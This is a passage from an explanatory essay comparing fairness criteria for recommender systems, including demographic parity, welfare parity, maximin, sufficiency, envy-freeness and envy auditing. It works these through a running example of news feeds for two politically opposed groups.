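The last column is the parity measure. Penalizing it narrowed the gap between women and men but made value unfairness, underestimation and overestimation worse. Penalizing value unfairness improved every column and cut the prediction error by more than half, but it left most of the gap in place, as it should have. If the three kinds of course were equally common, a system that made no errors would still show a gap of 0.24 because of what the simulated students liked.

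The results on real data were much weaker. Yao and Huang used 2,953 people's ratings of 1,006 movies in five genres, on a scale from 1 to 5. Penalizing the parity gap between women and men reduced it from 0.036 to 0.010, while value unfairness went from 0.234 to 0.236, a change well within the noise. Penalizing value unfairness lowered it only to 0.223.

This is probably because women and men didn't disagree much about these movies. Both gave action films an average of 3.45, and the largest difference was for musicals, which women rated 3.79 and men 3.58. They differed mainly in how often they rated each genre. The harm from parity depends on how far apart the groups' tastes are. Switching from the sorted feed to the single-source feed lowers group B's chance of liking an article from 0.6 to 0.2, a drop of 0.4, but the drop would be only 0.04 if the two chances were 0.42 and 0.38. The simulated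 students are closer than the movie raters to partisans choosing between news sources, although the students' tastes are invented.

For fair exposure, the main weakness of the four measures is that they evaluate the platform's predictions but not what it decides to show. If it correctly predicts 0.6 and 0.2, it scores a perfect zero on all four measures, whichever of the four feeds it then chooses. Errors can also cancel out within a group. If the platform overestimates the values for half of B's members by 0.3 and underestimates them for the other half by 0.3, B's average error is zero. Vassøy and Langseth describe a later variant that avoids this by taking the absolute value of each user's error before averaging.

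Yao and Huang also acknowledge a difficulty in assuming that people's ratings reflect their true preferences, since a student might rate a course poorly because the classroom was unwelcoming.

### What happened to parity

Researchers soon adopted the new measures but kept using demographic parity. *A Fairness-aware Hybrid Recommender System* (2018), for example, reported both for movie ratings. Vassøy and Langseth call the new measures some of the few in the field to have gained "a semblance of recognition".

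*Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering* (2020) repeated the objection in different words, accepting demographic parity only when preferences have "no legitimate relationship" to the protected attributes. The word "legitimate" allows parity in cases that Yao and Huang's wording excludes. If girls lose interest in computing because teachers discourage them, their preferences are related to gender, but one might still want a system that recommends programming courses to women and men equally. That argument is harder to make for political news. Liking a party's case is a large part of supporting it, so the link between group and preference doesn't look like the result of an earlier injustice, though it could partly result from what platforms have shown people.

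Other researchers continued to require independence. *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) requires a user's predicted score for every item to be independent of the user's sensitive features. It does this by making the system's internal representation of the user independent of those features. If political affiliation were the sensitive feature, the system would have to ignore anything in a person's reading history that revealed their party. It could no longer predict that group A likes a more than group B does, and it could not produce the sorted feed.

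A different line of work compares how well the system serves each group. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, found that the most active 5% of shoppers in several Amazon datasets got much better recommendations than everyone else. Reordering the lists to narrow the gap also improved average quality, since most users were in the badly served group. This approach doesn't require the two groups to see the same products. Ekstrand (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, argues that fairness for users should start from the specific problem, noting that the best items for one user may not be the best for another.

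Both approaches can be called "consistent fairness", which at the group level means treating different groups similarly. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) found that this was the most common definition in the more than 60 papers they reviewed for *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems*. But the similarity can be in the scores the system gives or in how accurate its recommendations are. The sorted feed shows the two groups very different content but serves them equally well.

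The same disagreement has arisen over chatbots that make recommendations. *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (2023) compares the recommendations for each sensitive group with those for a neutral request, and measures unfairness by how much the similarity varies between groups. Suppose a chatbot recommends item a when it knows nothing about the user, item a to group A and item b to group B. Only group A's recommendation matches the neutral one, so the chatbot scores badly. *CFaiRLLM* (2024) also compares recommendations with the user's own preferences, and by that standard the chatbot serves both groups equally well.

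### How much is left of the two metrics

Demographic parity and equal opportunity can both be calculated for the four feeds, and each gives a clear pass or fail, so "not applicable" is too strong if taken literally. A gap can also be a reason to investigate, as it is with loans. If source a reaches 100% of one group and 0% of the other, the platform is probably sorting its users by party.

The calculation can't establish that the platform has wronged anyone. When a bank approves 50% of one group and 30% of another, the second group has received less of something both wanted. But if a platform shows source a to 100% of one group and 0% of another, both groups may have received exactly what they wanted, and if it shows source a to 100% of both, one group may have lost nearly everything it cared about. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the groups prefer, and the rates add little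 to that knowledge.

The objection applies to the people who look at content, and much less to the people being shown. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) considers demographic parity for a dating app, which would give white and non-white users equal exposure on average, and finds that it seems fitting for romance, though it also reports the criticism that groups seldom have equal claims to equal shares. Still, nearly everyone with a dating profile wants it to be seen, so a group whose profiles get less exposure loses something its members want. People browsing the profiles share no such goal, because they are looking for different partners.

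## Measuring welfare instead of outcomes

Counting how many people in each group see an article is misleading if the article is worth more to one group than to the other. The obvious fix is to measure how much the article is worth to the people who see it. Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, developed this approach for machine learning in general. They trace the problem to an assumption behind many group metrics, that "fair predictions have fair outcomes". This assumption fails whenever the same prediction helps some people and harms others, as when a bank lends both to people who will repay and to people who will default.

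They replace the prediction Ŷ with W, the person's welfare, and require

P(W ≥ τ | A) = P(W ≥ τ | B)

where τ (tau) is the lowest level of welfare that counts as a good result. They call this welfare demographic parity. If a yes is worth 1 to everyone, a no is worth 0 and τ is 1, the formula turns back into ordinary demographic parity.

Blandin and Kash tested the idea on 1,000 German loan applications, with men and women as the groups. The dataset assigns a loss of 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid and 5 to lending to someone who defaults. They treated these as the applicant's losses too and set τ at −1, so that everyone who didn't default had a good enough result. Two of the four algorithms they compared were more accurate and did better on demographic parity and equal opportunity, while the other two had lower losses and did better on welfare parity. A bank would therefore pick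 a different "fair" algorithm depending on whether it measured decisions or welfare.

Much of the moral judgment goes into choosing τ, as the lopsided bank shows. It lends to 50 people in each group, but 30 of its borrowers in group B default and none in group A do. With τ at −1, 100% of A and 70% of B have a good enough result, so the bank fails. But a bank that refuses everyone passes, with 100% in both groups, because a wrongful refusal is good enough at this τ.

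The published version, *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities* (2023), renames welfare "benefit" and the criterion "utility demographic parity". It keeps the threshold as the main form but also defines an alternative that compares averages:

E[W | A] = E[W | B]

Equal averages can also hide unfair treatment. In an example from the earlier version, a company equalizes average pay by giving a few senior minority employees enormous salaries while underpaying the rest.

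### Who counts as qualified

Equal opportunity compares only people with Y = 1, such as those who would repay a loan, and a news feed has no obvious equivalent. Blandin and Kash count a person as qualified if some available decision would be good for both that person and the decision-maker. A skilled job applicant qualifies because hiring her would benefit her and the employer. In symbols, Γ = 1 if some decision rule would give the person welfare of at least τ at a cost to the decision-maker of at most ρ, and the requirement becomes

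P(W ≥ τ | Γ = 1, A) = P(W ≥ τ | Γ = 1, B).

The word "available" matters because without it, a decision-maker can influence who looks qualified. In Blandin and Kash's example, some inmates will reoffend only if a judge detains them. The judge detains 40 of the 60 such inmates in the minority and 20 of the 40 in the majority. The 60 detained inmates then reoffend, so ordinary equal opportunity leaves them out. Among the people who do not reoffend, the judge releases 60% in each group, which looks fair. But among those who would not reoffend if released, the judge releases 69% of the minority and 75% of the majority.

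In the running example, a person qualifies if they would like at least one of the two articles, since a like benefits the platform too. If liking one article is independent of liking the other, 68 of the 100 people in each group qualify. The sorted feed shows 60 of those 68, or 88%, an article they like in both groups. The single-source feed shows one to 88% of qualified people in A but only 29% in B, so it fails this test, although it passed when equal opportunity was applied to each source separately. A platform with perfect predictions of everyone's tastes could fail the source-by-source test, but it passes this one with 100% in both groups.

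### When the old metrics already measure welfare

Baumann and colleagues split any group fairness criterion into four choices:

- the utility, meaning what each decision is worth to the people it affects
- the relevant groups
- the claim differentiator, a feature that gives some people a stronger claim than others
- the pattern of justice, such as equality.

Demographic parity has no claim differentiator. Equal opportunity uses Y as its claim differentiator and applies only to people with Y = 1. Both use equality as the pattern.

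The framework lets us prove exactly when a standard metric amounts to equal welfare. A loan decision has four possible values: w₁₁ for a loan that the borrower repays, w₁₀ for a loan that ends in default, w₀₁ for refusing someone who would have repaid, and w₀₀ for refusing someone who would have defaulted.

| Metric | Same as equal average welfare among | If |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone | w₁₁ = w₁₀ and w₀₁ = w₀₀, a yes and a no differ in value, and no value depends on group |
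| Equal opportunity | People with Y = 1 | w₁₁ and w₀₁ differ, and neither depends on group |

When the conditions for demographic parity hold, the welfare gap equals the gap in approval rates multiplied by the difference in value between approval and rejection.

Identity-aligned preferences violate the last condition, that the values must not depend on group. Let a yes mean "shown source a". In group A, a yes is worth 0.6 and a no is worth 0.2, while in group B a yes is worth 0.2 and a no is worth 0.6. If a share x of group A and a share y of group B see source a, average welfare is 0.2 + 0.4x in A and 0.6 − 0.4y in B. The gap between them is

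0.4(x + y − 1).

If both groups had the same values, the welfare gap would be 0.4(x − y), which is zero whenever demographic parity holds. In the single-source feed, x and y are both 1, so the gap in rates is zero, but the welfare gap is 0.4, the largest possible.

Baumann and colleagues mention that their framework could be extended to values that vary by group, because people differ in what they can do with the same resources. *Freer than others*, in the London Review of Books, gives the example of food, where equal portions do not nourish people equally because they differ in weight, age and health. But everyone needs food, so a larger portion generally helps a hungry person, even if it helps some more than others. When two groups have opposed tastes in news, however, giving group B more of what group A has makes B worse off.

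### Equal welfare on the four feeds

The sorted feed gives both groups 0.6 and the even mix gives both 0.4, so these two feeds pass. The single-source feed (0.6 and 0.2) and the one-sided mix (0.6 and 0.4) fail.

Measuring welfare removes the labelling problem. If a yes meant "shown source b" instead, the values would swap along with the decisions, and each group's average would stay the same. The results match those of demographic parity with the label "shown one's own source", but only because the two groups' preferences mirror each other. If B's chances of liking its own and the other article were 0.5 and 0.1, the sorted feed would still show everyone their own source, but welfare would be 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B.

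With a threshold τ, the verdicts depend on its value. Let W be a person's chance of liking the article they see. If τ is 0.5, the same two feeds pass. If τ is 0.2, everyone has a good enough result in all four feeds, so all four pass, including the single-source feed.

The sorted feed and the even mix both satisfy equal welfare, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer mixing. A feed that showed each group only the other side's article would also satisfy it, with a welfare of 0.2 for both groups. A platform that wanted to maximize welfare as well as equalize it would choose the sorted feed.

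Someone could build a preference for mixing into W. Blandin and Kash tried something similar when they compared two maps dividing Chicago into 50 wards. They began with a common definition of fair clustering, which made a resident's benefit depend on how racially balanced the ward was. But they had trouble explaining why a balanced ward was good for its residents, since a group with a slight majority in every ward could win them all. So they instead measured a resident's benefit by the share of the ward's residents who belonged to the same group, and later adjusted that share for turnout.

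A platform could also define welfare as how balanced a person's news is, but it would then have to explain to readers how they benefit from an article they are less likely to like. Blandin and Kash see making such disagreements explicit as an advantage of their approach.

### Comparing one group's welfare with another's

Equal chances of liking an article mean equal welfare only if a like is worth the same to both groups. Suppose a like is worth twice as much to group B, perhaps because B has few other news sources it trusts. The sorted feed then gives A a welfare of 0.6 and B a welfare of 1.2. To make these equal without changing A's feed, the platform would have to show source a to 75% of B, which would cut B's chance of liking an article from 0.6 to 0.3. This would benefit nobody in A, and the platform would be guessing how much a like is worth to each group.

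In *What Is Equality?* (1981), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin accepts that such comparisons are often indeterminate, but thinks equality of welfare could still be a useful ideal if the unclear cases were not too numerous. He rejects it for other reasons. For the four feeds, the comparison can be fairly rough. The single-source feed would give A and B equal welfare only if a like were worth three times as much to B as to A. For the one-sided mix, a like would need to be worth only one and a half times as much to B, so the verdict on that feed is less secure.

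A platform could instead decide that everyone's likes count the same, as everyone's vote does. In *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) notes that one can make a similar choice for utility, a measure of how satisfied people are, by scaling it so that the numbers express how much each person's gains ought to matter. The numbers then no longer describe how well off people are, and Sen says there is little to object to in this choice because it has so little content.

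A threshold requires less information. Blandin and Kash point out that it's enough to know whether each person got a result that counts as good, which could mean the article that person prefers. But this would treat someone who slightly prefers article a the same as someone who strongly dislikes article b. Envy-freeness avoids comparing welfare across groups by having each group judge both feeds by its own tastes.

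### Levelling down

The one-sided mix gives A a welfare of 0.6 and B 0.4, and the even mix gives both 0.4. Switching to the even mix makes the feed pass the equal-welfare test, but A loses a third of its welfare and B gains nothing. Philosophers have raised the levelling-down objection to such changes, which is that it seems wrong to count a change as an improvement in fairness if it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, still lists this objection among the main criticisms of group fairness criteria.

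In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) describe ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, when only forty units exist. If the medicine were shared equally, each person would get four units and all ten would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

Demographic parity can also level down. Baumann and colleagues imagine a cancer drug with side effects that are more common in a minority group. A patient scores −0.4 without the drug, 0 with the drug and no side effects, and −0.8 with side effects. The drug is worth taking only if the patient has at least a 50% chance of avoiding side effects. For a patient with a 40% chance, the expected score with the drug is 0.6 × (−0.8) = −0.48, which is worse than the −0.4 without it. A hospital that already treats everyone above 50% can equalize treatment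 rates only by treating minority patients whom the drug will probably harm, or by refusing majority patients whom it would probably help.

One reply is that equality is only one value among several. According to Hertweck and colleagues, the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin defend equality as the best account of justice, even when it requires levelling down. Their claim is about justice alone, before it is weighed against other values. On this view, the even mix could be more just than the one-sided mix and still be the wrong choice overall.

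Another reply, suggested by Baumann and colleagues, is to combine equality with a baseline for each group that rules out levelling down. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) presents a training method that can guarantee a "no-harm" principle. This works well when the baseline is acceptable. But if the platform would otherwise run the sorted feed, the baseline is 0.6 for both groups, and any mixing would violate it.

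### Should a group that enjoys little get more?

Suppose group B is harder to please, with a 0.3 chance of liking its own side's article and a 0.1 chance of liking the other side's. Group A's chances stay at 0.6 and 0.2. All four feeds now fail, including the sorted feed, which gives A 0.6 and B 0.3. No feed can raise B above 0.3, so the platform can make the groups equal without hurting B only by lowering A to 0.3, which means showing A's own source to just a quarter of A's members.

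Suppose the platform has 30 slots to divide between one member of group A and one member of group B, and it fills each person's slots with articles from their own side.

| Aim | Slots for A, B | Expected likes for A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal slots | 15, 15 | 9, 4.5 |
| Equal welfare | 10, 20 | 6, 6 |
| Most likes in total | 30, 0 | 18, 0 |

Sen makes a similar comparison with income. He imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any income as someone who is very easily pleased. Maximizing total utility would give the disabled person less money, on top of the disadvantage they already have. Equalizing utility would give them more, which seems right, but it would also give more to people who have to be "deluged in champagne and buried in caviar" to get the satisfaction others get from a sandwich and a beer.

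Dworkin raises the same difficulty with a wealthy man writing his will. One of his children is blind, and the others are a playboy with expensive tastes, an aspiring politician, a sculptor who works in costly materials and a poet with humble needs. Most people would give extra to the blind child but not to the playboy. The politician and the sculptor fall somewhere in between.

Whether group B should get more slots depends on why its members get so little enjoyment. If source b can afford only two reporters and its articles are thin, B's position is closer to the blind child's, though better articles would help more than extra slots. If B's articles are as good as A's and B's members are choosier, they are more like the playboy. The figure is 0.3 in both cases, so the platform can't distinguish them by measuring welfare.

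Cohen, whom Hertweck and colleagues classify as a luck egalitarian, offers a way to distinguish them. Luck egalitarians want equality in conditions that people did not choose, so group B would have a claim to more if its members couldn't help being hard to please, but not if they had deliberately cultivated expensive tastes. This answers Dworkin's example fairly well but is hard to apply to news. People often inherit their politics from their parents and then spend years choosing what to read, and a platform has no good way to separate the two. Low enjoyment therefore seems a better reason to investigate the cause than to give a group more slots automatically.

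High enjoyment can mislead as well. Sen changes his example so that the disabled person is cheerful and as satisfied as anyone else. Under equal utility, that person then gets nothing extra, although the disability is the same. Similarly, readers who are used to poor coverage may like almost everything they see and so appear well served.

### Maximin and sufficiency

Equality is one of several possible patterns of justice. Under maximin, the platform chooses the feed in which the worse-off group does best. Under sufficiency, every group must reach some minimum, here 0.4, and inequality above it doesn't matter.

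| Feed | Welfare of A, B | Equality | Worse-off group's welfare | Sufficiency at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted feed | 0.6, 0.6 | Passes | 0.6 | Passes |
| Single-source feed | 0.6, 0.2 | Fails | 0.2 | Fails |
| Even mix | 0.4, 0.4 | Passes | 0.4 | Passes |
| One-sided mix | 0.6, 0.4 | Fails | 0.4 | Passes |

Maximin ranks the sorted feed highest. It ranks the even mix and the one-sided mix equally, so it gives no reason to lower A's welfare to B's level. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the welfare of the next worst-off group, and it ranks the one-sided mix higher. When B is hard to please, maximin again ranks the sorted feed highest and leaves A at 0.6.

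But maximin does not solve the problem of expensive tastes. With 30 slots to share, it gives 10 to A and 20 to B, just as equalizing welfare does, because B is worse off than A whenever it gets fewer than 20.

Sen criticizes leximin for ignoring how much people gain or lose and how many of them there are. Maximin ignores both too. Suppose a new feed raised B's welfare from 0.20 to 0.21 and lowered A's from 0.60 to 0.21. Maximin would favor the change even if A had a million members and B had a hundred.

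Sufficiency limits how much people with expensive tastes can claim. If the minimum were three likes per person, A would need 5 of the 30 slots and B would need 10, and the platform could use the other 15 however it wanted. But the minimum is hard to choose. Five units of medicine is a natural minimum if people die with less, but there is no natural minimum for the chance of liking an article. All four feeds pass if the minimum chance is set at 0.2, but only the sorted feed passes at 0.5.

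The result also depends on whether the minimum applies to groups or to individuals. If every person had to reach 0.4 with the article they see, the even mix would fail, because half of each group sees the other side's article. Hertweck and colleagues argue that theories of justice usually concern individuals, and that group metrics check whether the shortfalls affect one group more than another. Their sufficiency check compares the share of each group above the threshold, using the same formula as welfare demographic parity. They point out that a system can pass even if only 1% of each group reaches the threshold.

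These patterns depend only on welfare, and the sorted feed gives both groups the most welfare available, so none of them ranks mixing above it. Sen calls the view that only welfare matters "welfarism" and rejects it. One of his counterexamples is equal pay for equal work. A woman can demand the same pay as the men doing her job without showing that she is less happy than they are. If both groups ought to see some of the other side's news even though they enjoy it less, the reason may likewise have to be something other than welfare.

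## Envy-freeness and other criteria built on preferences

Equal welfare is hard to apply because a platform can't easily tell whether a like is worth as much to group A as to group B. Economists studying how to divide goods fairly faced the same problem, and one of their criteria, envy-freeness, avoids the comparison. An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers somebody else's share to their own. "Envy" here means any such preference, whether or not the person feels resentful.

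The economist Duncan Foley proposed the test in 1967. Velez (2016), in *Fairness and externalities*, quotes his instructions: "Ask each person to imagine changing places with every other". If nobody is willing to change, the allocation is equitable. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, gave the test its usual form, which compares only the shares:

uᵢ(sᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sⱼ) for any two people i and j,

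where sᵢ is person i's share and uᵢ(sᵢ) is what it is worth to i. Both sides of the inequality use i's own tastes.

Envy-freeness neither guarantees equal welfare nor follows from it. Suppose a sister who plays music and a brother who drives inherit a piano and a car. If she gets the piano and he gets the car, neither envies the other, even if she is thrilled and he is merely satisfied. If the items are swapped, each envies the other, even if they are equally disappointed.

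Velez also reports that the economist Kolm read envy-freeness as a kind of equal opportunity. If everyone could choose from all the shares in an envy-free allocation, each person would be content to keep their own. But an envy-free allocation can leave everyone with very little. If the siblings burn the piano and the car, for example, neither envies the other. Varian therefore called an allocation fair only if it was also efficient, meaning that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

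The idea spread to philosophy. Dworkin rejected equality of welfare in favor of equality of resources, and he relied heavily on envy-freeness for that ideal, according to the *Editors' Note* to a later essay by Varian.

### Goods that don't run out

Balcan, Dick and colleagues (2018), in *Envy-Free Classification*, applied the test to algorithms that give people outcomes such as credit card offers or advertisements. An algorithm h may give person x a lottery over several outcomes, h(x), and the requirement is

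u(x, h(x)) ≥ u(x, h(x′)) for any two people x and x′,

where u is the expected value of a lottery to x. In their example, Bob gets a credit card offer with worse terms than Alice's, such as a higher annual fee. This is not unfair if the rewards on his card suit him better.

Unlike a slice of cake, the same article can go to any number of people, so a platform can always avoid envy by showing everyone their favorite. Envy-freeness only constrains a platform that has another goal, such as more revenue.

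Envy-freeness is a poor test of fairness for loans. If everyone wants the loan, anyone with a lower chance of getting it envies anyone with a higher chance, so the bank would have to give every applicant the same chance, including those who will default. Balcan and colleagues call this unreasonable and recommend envy-freeness for cases where people's preferences vary more.

They also studied whether a platform can guarantee envy-freeness for people whose tastes it hasn't measured, by finding a rule that causes no envy among a sample of users and extending it to everyone else. If the rule can take any form and q numbers describe each person, a sample of 4^q/2 people can be too small in the worst case. For ten numbers, that is more than half a million people. If the platform chooses from a simple enough family of rules, the sample size it needs grows almost in proportion to the family's complexity.

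### Four feeds without envy

Let x again be the share of group A that sees source a, and y the share of group B that does. Group A's chance of liking an article is 0.2 + 0.4x with its own feed and 0.2 + 0.4y with B's feed, so A has no envy if x ≥ y. Group B's chance is 0.6 − 0.4y with its own feed and 0.6 − 0.4x with A's feed, so B also has no envy if x ≥ y.

All four feeds satisfy it. The last row of the table adds a feed that doesn't, in which A gets the even mix and B gets only a.

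| Feed | A's value for its own feed, B's feed | B's value for its own feed, A's feed | Who envies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted feed | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 | Nobody |
| Single-source feed | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2 | Nobody |
| Even mix | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | Nobody |
| One-sided mix | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2 | Nobody |
| A: half a, half b; B: all a | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.4 | Both groups |

With the feed in the last row, both groups would gain by trading, so the platform has clearly made a mistake that it can fix without making either group worse off.

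The condition x ≥ y also explains how envy-freeness is related to demographic parity. If both groups preferred source a, group A would have no envy when x ≥ y and group B would have none when y ≥ x, so envy-freeness would require x = y. This is demographic parity with "shown source a" as the outcome. Envy-freeness between groups is therefore equivalent to demographic parity when both groups want the same outcome. When their tastes are opposed, demographic parity (x = y) is only one edge of the much larger set of envy-free feeds (x ≥ y).

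For this test, it is enough to know that each group prefers its own source, whereas equal welfare depends on the exact figures 0.6 and 0.2.

These conclusions apply before the platform picks who sees which article. Afterward, half of group A in the even mix sees b and would want to trade with the other half. In the single-source feed, still nobody would want to trade, because everyone sees the same article.

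### Preferring one's own rule

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, brought envy-freeness to groups. They had in mind decision-makers who use a separate rule for each group, for example because different facts predict repayment for men and for women. Let θ_A be the rule for group A, and let G_A(θ_A) be the share of group A that gets the beneficial outcome under it. Their first criterion, preferred treatment, requires

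G_A(θ_A) ≥ G_A(θ_B) and G_B(θ_B) ≥ G_B(θ_A).

Envy-freeness requires each group to do at least as well under its own rule as under the other group's. For example, women might get fewer loans than men and still prefer their own rule, because the men's rule would approve even fewer of the women's applications.

The other criterion, preferred impact, starts from a rule θ′ that satisfies demographic parity and requires that no group do worse than it would under θ′:

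G_A(θ) ≥ G_A(θ′) and G_B(θ) ≥ G_B(θ′).

This preference-based criterion is based on an idea from bargaining theory, in which two parties who can't agree fall back on a default. Here the default is the parity rule. The criterion also lets a bank avoid levelling down, which means making the better-off group worse off just to equalise the two groups.

Zafar and colleagues tried both criteria on 20,000 simulated people. With no fairness requirement, the rules were 87% accurate and gave the good outcome to 16% of one group and 85% of the other. The worse-off group would have had a rate of 20% under the other group's rule, so there was slight envy. Enforcing demographic parity removed the gap but cut accuracy to 57%. Preferred treatment kept accuracy at 87%, with rates of 20% and 84%. So rules can satisfy preferred treatment while one group gets the good outcome about four times as often as the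 other.

Preferred impact had an accuracy in between, at 76%. But the better-off group envied the other group's rule, under which it would have got 96% instead of the 86% it got under its own. The researchers also trained rules on real data about re-offending, income and police stops. Requiring either criterion alone reduced accuracy less than requiring parity did. Requiring both made the rules for the income data slightly less accurate than the parity rule.

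These criteria let groups prefer different rules, but each group judges a rule only by how often it gets a beneficial outcome that is the same for every group, so the criteria don't cover groups with different tastes. If the beneficial outcome is "shown source a", preferred treatment requires x ≥ y for group A and y ≥ x for group B, so x = y, which is demographic parity again. Preferred impact can be worse. If the single-source feed is the default, the sorted feed fails because the share of group B that sees source a falls from 100% to 0%, even though group B's chance of liking its article rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

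Counting likes, rather than how often *a* is shown, solves both problems. Preferred treatment then becomes the condition x ≥ y, and the sorted feed counts as an improvement over the single-source feed.

### Similar people with different wishes

Envy-freeness ignores whether some people have a stronger claim than others. A well-known alternative, individual fairness, is all about claims. Dwork and colleagues proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness*, and it requires a decision-maker to treat similar people similarly:

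D(π(i), π(j)) ≤ d(i, j).

Here π(i) is the lottery over outcomes that person i gets, D is the distance between two lotteries, and d is how much i and j differ in ways that matter for the decision. If two people are equally qualified, d is 0 and they must get the same lottery.

*Preference-Informed Fairness* uses a career fair for software developers to illustrate the problem. Three students have similar grades in computer science, and each can have one interview. Student i most wants to meet employer X, student j wants Y and student k wants Z, perhaps because of where they want to live. The university could give all three their first choice, but individual fairness forbids this because similar students would get different outcomes. If their grades are identical, all three must get the same lottery over X, Y and Z, so their chances of getting their first choices add up to at most 1, an average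 of at most one in three.

The loss grows with the number of options. If each person wants only one of ten sources, and equally many people want each, treating everyone alike achieves only a tenth of the possible welfare. The loss is smaller in the running example, where a feed that treats everyone alike gives an average welfare of at most 0.4, while the sorted feed gives 0.6.

Envy-freeness permits giving the three students their first choices, but it creates a problem when a fourth student, ℓ, arrives. Student ℓ also wants X most but has much lower grades than i, and the university gives ℓ no interview. Because ℓ envies i, the allocation is not envy-free, although it seems reasonable for the university to prefer the student with better grades when slots are scarce.

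The proposed solution, preference-informed individual fairness, combines the two ideas. When comparing i with j, look for an alternative lottery p that i could have received, such that

- p is close enough to what j got: D(p, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j)
- i likes their actual lottery at least as much as p.

If such a p exists for every pair, the allocation is fair. Student i gets an interview at X, and student j gets one at Y. Giving i an interview at Y would have treated them alike, but i prefers X and so has no complaint. For student ℓ, suppose D is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one lottery into the other, and the difference in qualifications d(ℓ, i) is 0.6. Since i gets X for certain, p must include at least a 40% chance of X. The university must therefore give ℓ something at least as good as a 40% chance of X. If the difference in qualifications were 1, it would not have to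 give ℓ anything.

Any allocation that satisfies individual fairness also satisfies the new definition, because i's own lottery can serve as p. An envy-free allocation satisfies it too, since p can be j's lottery.

The new definition adds little for a news feed. Nobody is better qualified than anyone else to read an article, so d is 0 for every pair. The alternative p then has to be exactly what the other person got, and the definition reduces to envy-freeness. If political differences were instead treated as relevant and d were set to 1 between the groups, every feed in the table would pass in comparisons between the groups, including the one in which both groups want to trade.

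*Preference-Informed Fairness* also revises demographic parity directly to account for a protected group's preferences. A decision passes if every member of the protected group likes their actual outcome at least as much as the one they would get under parity, with the other group's outcomes unchanged. For example, if group B is protected, the label is "shown source a", and all of B's members prefer b, the sorted feed now passes because parity would mean showing a to everyone in B. The feed that gives A the even mix and B only a still fails because parity would mean showing b to half of B, who would be better off.

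Both repairs assume that people's preferences are known. *Preference-Informed Fairness* notes that learning preferences from behavior can introduce new bias, for instance if the estimates are less accurate for a minority.

### Checking a recommender for envy

Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, worked out how to test for envy when nobody knows the users' preferences in advance. They allow a small tolerance ε (epsilon), so a system is ε-envy-free if

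u_m(π_n) ≤ u_m(π_m) + ε for any two users m and n.

Here π_m is the rule that picks recommendations for user m, and u_m is the average reward m gets from a rule. If the reward is 1 for a like and 0 otherwise, an ε of 0.05 means getting another user's recommendations would raise the share of items any user likes by at most five percentage points.

An auditor can't tell from the platform's existing records whether user m would prefer user n's recommendations, because the records cover only what each user was shown. The auditor has to experiment by sometimes showing user m what the system would have recommended to user n. This is more intrusive than counting who saw what, and Do and colleagues say auditors must check for ethical and privacy problems first.

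They treat the experiment as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler with several machines must learn which pays best while losing as little as possible. Here each "arm" is another user's recommendations, and the baseline is the user's own. The algorithm, called OCEF, keeps a range of plausible values for each and repeats these steps:

1. Pick one of the remaining arms.
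2. Show an item from that arm, unless doing so might pull the user's average reward too far below the baseline. In that case, or if the baseline's range isn't yet the narrowest, show one of the user's own recommendations.
3. Record the user's reaction and narrow the range.
4. Drop any arm that is almost certainly no more than ε better than the baseline.
5. Report envy if some arm is almost certainly better than the baseline. Report no envy if no arms are left.

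The auditor sets the limit in step 2. If it is 5% and a user normally likes 40% of recommendations, the average during the audit must stay at or above 38%. A stricter limit can shorten the audit, because showing more of the user's own recommendations gives a more precise baseline, but if the limit is too strict, the auditor learns about the other arms too slowly.

An audit doesn't always make users worse off. In one simulation, users liked 30% of their own recommendations and 60% of somebody else's, and they were better off during the audit than before it.

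Comparing every user with every other would take far too long on a large platform, so Do and colleagues also define a weaker guarantee that allows for a few envious users and a few enviable feeds. In their tests, at least 90% of users had to be free of serious envy, meaning that at most 10% of other users' recommendations would beat their own by more than 0.05. To certify this with 95% confidence, the auditor needs to sample only 41 users and compare each with 75 others, however many users the platform has.

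The researchers used Last.fm music data and MovieLens film ratings, with about 2,000 users in each dataset, and filled in missing preferences with a model. They then compared recommendations that were best for each user with recommendations that pushed everyone toward equal welfare.

| | Last.fm, equal welfare | Last.fm, best for each | MovieLens, equal welfare | MovieLens, best for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
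| Total welfare | 1,552 | 1,726 | 1,671 | 1,761 |
| Average envy | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Users with envy above 0.05 | 61% | 0% | 13% | 0% |

Pursuing equal welfare reduced total welfare by 10% on Last.fm and 5% on MovieLens, and it created envy where there had been none. This is levelling down on a larger scale. To equalize welfare, the system has to give worse recommendations than it could to users whose tastes the catalog serves well, and those users would be better off with somebody else's recommendations.

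Envy also arose from a crude model of people's tastes. When matrix factorization described each user and item with a single number, everyone got the same popular items, so nobody envied anyone. With a few more numbers, the system began to personalize, but badly, and envy appeared. Envy declined once the model had enough numbers to capture people's tastes well.

### Two rules about items

Some fairness rules protect the items on a platform instead of its users, and Do and colleagues asked whether these rules cause envy. Parity of exposure gives each category of items exposure in proportion to its number of items, while equity of exposure does so in proportion to how relevant its items are to the user. According to their Proposition 1, if the platform gives each user the best feed the rule allows, parity of exposure never causes envy, but equity of exposure can.

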